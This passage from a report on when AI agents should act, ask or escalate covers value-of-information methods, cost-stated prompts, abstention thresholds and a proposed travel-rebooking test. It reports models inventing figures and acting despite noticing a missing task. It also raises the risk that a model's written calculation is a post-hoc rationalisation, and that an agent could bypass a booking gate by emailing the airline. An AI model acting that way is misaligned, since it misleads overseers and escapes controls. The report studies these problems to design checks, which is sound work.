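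The utilities have a weakness too, since a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to calculate an expected utility, as the umbrella example showed. A Bradley–Terry model converts the rankings into utilities by placing two outcomes further apart the more consistently one outranks the other, but this distance may have little to do with the difference in revenue. The rankings matched those of the paper's authors 65% to 70% of the time, while the authors agreed with one another 77.5% of the time.

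### Working out whether a question is worth asking

DeLLMa recommends an action without asking the farmer anything. More recent systems return to LookOut's problem of whether to ask first, and calculate the value of a question from what the answer might change.

Suppose a user asks for a flight to London and is equally likely to want the morning or the afternoon one. The right flight is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.4, so booking immediately is worth 0.7 on average. Asking the user would raise this to 1, so it is worthwhile if the interruption lowers the value by less than 0.3. If the user hardly minded which flight they got, so that the wrong one was worth 0.95, asking would add only 0.025, although the assistant would be just as uncertain. An assistant that asked whenever its confidence was below 90% would ask in both cases.

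Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do this calculation in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. The model estimated the probabilities of what the user wanted and how the user would answer. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives, including confidence thresholds, separately for each condition. The following scores are for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a guessing game that mixes animals with diagnoses, where a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much as a correct animal.

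| Cost of a question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

In the last row, the best alternative was never to ask. A system with accurate probabilities would ask only when asking raised its expected utility, so on average it should not do worse than one that never asks. Unless the −0.96 was bad luck, the model must have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. They also supplied the possible actions and questions themselves, and assumed that a user minds the tenth question no more than the first.

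*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) added the possibility that the user will correct a mistake afterwards. Its system, REVOIR, compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps receiving a correction. When corrections were allowed in a test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections, while every other method needed more.

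On simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Longer reasoning did not close the gap for reasoning models without REVOIR. In the question-answering test, they generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

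Language models simulated the users in these tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call trials with real people an important next step towards deployment, so REVOIR, like DeLLMa, is still a research prototype. It is unclear whether any commercial assistant decides when to ask this way.

### Do stated costs change what a model does?

Many agents have no such calculation built in. Their developers describe the costs in a prompt and let the language model decide. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether models choose sensibly between acting on their own prediction and passing a case to a person. The cases included loan applications, hotel bookings and comments that might be abusive. The prompt also stated how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases.

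If the loss from a mistake is w, the loss from passing the case on is l, and the prediction is right with probability p, the average loss from acting is (1 − p)w. A model should therefore act when p is above 1 − l/w, which is 75% if a mistake is four times as bad as passing the case on.

When they weren't told the costs, the eight models behaved very differently from one another. GPT-5-mini passed on half its cases when its expected accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when its expected accuracy was 91%. These thresholds would be right if a mistake cost about 2 and 11 times as much as passing a case on, respectively, so either could suit some employer. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was over 100%, which no positive cost for passing cases on would justify.

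The researchers then told two of the models that a mistake was four times as bad. The table shows how often these models made the choice that minimised expected loss at that ratio.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

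Qwen responded much more to the stated cost when it could reason at length. After training on worked calculations with cost ratios from 2 to 50, it made the right choice in every case but one, including in film recommendations, which it had not been trained on. The exception was an exact tie, so neither choice was wrong. The training taught it to do the arithmetic but not to judge how likely it was to be right. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, the trained model invented figures and its score fell to about 84%.

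Tests in which models may decline to answer have given mixed results. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9. Yet *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering hard questions as the penalty rose. Their scores improved when the researchers applied the best threshold to the models' reported confidence to decide which questions they should answer.

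*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes other experiments in which models did decline more often as penalties or thresholds rose, but not by the right amounts. Given a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of the questions. In one of these experiments, models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating expected value. These results are a reason to leave the comparison to code when the penalties are known.

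### A demonstration for a deployed agent

The test described below is original to this report. It is meant to show whether an expected utility calculation decides what a deployed agent does.

Suppose an agent manages a user's travel. An airline reschedules a flight, and the agent can rebook the user on another one, ask first, or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the user wants the new booking.

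| | Wanted | Unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebook | 1 | −3 | 4p − 3 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.2 | p − 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should do nothing when p is below 0.2, and ask when p is between 0.2 and about 0.93, where asking is better than both alternatives. Above that it should rebook, because 4p − 3 is then more than p − 0.2.

Suppose the airline starts allowing cheap cancellations, so that the harm of an unwanted booking falls from −3 to −1. Rebooking is then worth 2p − 1, and the upper switch point falls to 0.8. Before the change, an agent at p = 0.85 should ask, because asking is worth 0.65 and rebooking 0.4. After the change, it should rebook, because the value of rebooking has risen to 0.7. An agent that rebooks only when its confidence is above a fixed 93% would still ask.

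An agent could pass a test with a single change by following a hand-written rule to be bolder when cancellation is cheap. It would be harder for such a rule to match the correct behaviour across several changes of different sizes. If the utility of an unwanted booking is −h, the upper switch point is 1 − 0.2/h, so it should be 0.9 when h is 2 and 0.6 when h is 0.5. When h is below 0.25, the agent should never ask. If the user is in a meeting and a question lowers utility by 0.4 instead of 0.2, then with the original harm of −3 the lower switch point should rise to 0.4 and the upper one should fall to about 0.87. Doubling all the utilities should not change the agent's decisions.

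Most cases would be uninformative, since an agent with a fixed threshold makes the same choice as a maximiser whenever p is below 0.8 or above 0.93. The testers should therefore collect cases between those values and replay each one with both levels of harm, keeping everything else the same, including p. Otherwise the agent could switch because p had risen, since a user might be more willing to accept a new booking that is easy to cancel. One solution is to estimate p in a separate step, from inputs that exclude the cancellation terms, and use the same estimate in both replays.

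### Setting the utilities and checking the probabilities

A named person has to choose the utilities before the test. The user is the obvious choice, or the employer if the employer pays for the travel. A utility of −3 for an unwanted booking means that it cancels out the benefit of three wanted ones, and the user can say whether that sounds right. The developer should not adjust the utilities after seeing how the agent behaves, the way the ACAS X team tuned its costs, because the agent's choices would then no longer be a test.

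The values for asking hold only if the user always answers correctly and the agent then does as it is told. If users gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking would be worth 0.7 when they wanted the booking and −0.5 when they didn't, and the lower switch point would rise from 0.2 to about 0.42. The testers should measure how often users answer correctly before setting the values.

They also need to know whether the probabilities are accurate. When the agent gives a 95% probability that a booking is wanted, it should be right about 95% of the time. If it reports 95% when the truth is 85%, it will rebook for an expected utility of 0.4 when asking would have been worth 0.65. The testers can check accuracy by asking users afterwards about a random sample of cases, including some in which the agent did nothing. They need a large sample, because it is hard to tell 95% from 93% with only 100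 cases. As the medical tests showed, the probability a language model reports may also differ from the one that best explains its actions.

Inaccurate probabilities would not show that the agent had ignored its calculation, any more than a broken forecast feed did for the umbrella light.

### Making sure the calculation comes before the choice

For every decision, the agent should record the options, probabilities, utilities and resulting sums before it acts. If ordinary code compares the sums and only that code can make a booking, an engineer can confirm by reading the program that the sums determine what gets booked. The engineer also has to check whether the agent can change a booking some other way. An agent that can't rebook except through the code might still email the airline and ask it to change the flight.

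If the language model writes the calculation itself, the record is weaker evidence that the calculation decided the action. Even if the calculation appears first, the model may have already settled on an action and produced figures to match. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found a related problem when researchers hid the description of an agent's task. GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action in 37% to 95% of its responses, depending on the environment, when it could have asked what the task was. In some responses, the models acknowledged that the task was missing and then carried on. That may have been reasonable where the situation gave clues about the task, but acknowledging the missing information did not always change what the models did.

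The testers can check this by editing the calculation before the model acts on it. Suppose the model has written that p is 0.95 and that rebooking has the highest expected utility. The testers change p to 0.5 and correct all the sums, so that asking has the highest expected utility instead, and let the model continue. If it still rebooks, the written calculation did not determine its choice. They should also make edits that leave the best option unchanged, in case any edit makes the model more cautious.

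### Comparing the results with a simple rule

An agent could pass these tests without being much more useful than one that follows a fixed rule. Suppose p takes the values 0.1, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.95 equally often, the probabilities are accurate, and an unwanted booking has a utility of −1. The table gives the average utility per case.

| Agent | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | 0.475 |
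| Keeps the old thresholds of 0.2 and 0.93 | 0.4625 |
| Always asks | 0.4 |

The maximiser beats the fixed thresholds by only 0.0125, because they differ only at p = 0.85. If the calculation is slow or expensive, the simpler agent may be the better product. Dong and colleagues also found that a well-tuned confidence threshold could come close to their method in some tasks, although the best threshold changed with the task and the cost of a question. The case for the calculation is therefore strongest when the stakes vary a lot between decisions.

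A fair comparison would run the agents on the same kinds of cases with real users and count the computing time. Scoring them only by the utilities in the table would favour the maximiser, which was built to do well on those numbers. The comparison would also ask users which agent they would rather keep, without telling them how either works. If they prefer the agent with the lower score, the utilities probably left out something they care about.

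The list of options may be incomplete too. Many airlines will hold a seat for a day. Suppose holding one is worth 0.9 if the user wants the new flight and −0.1 otherwise, for an expected utility of p − 0.1. That is 0.1 better than asking, whatever p is. An agent without this option would go on asking, and every entry in its log would be correct. To catch such cases, someone who knows the travel business should read a random sample of the logs and note any better available action that the agent didn't consider.
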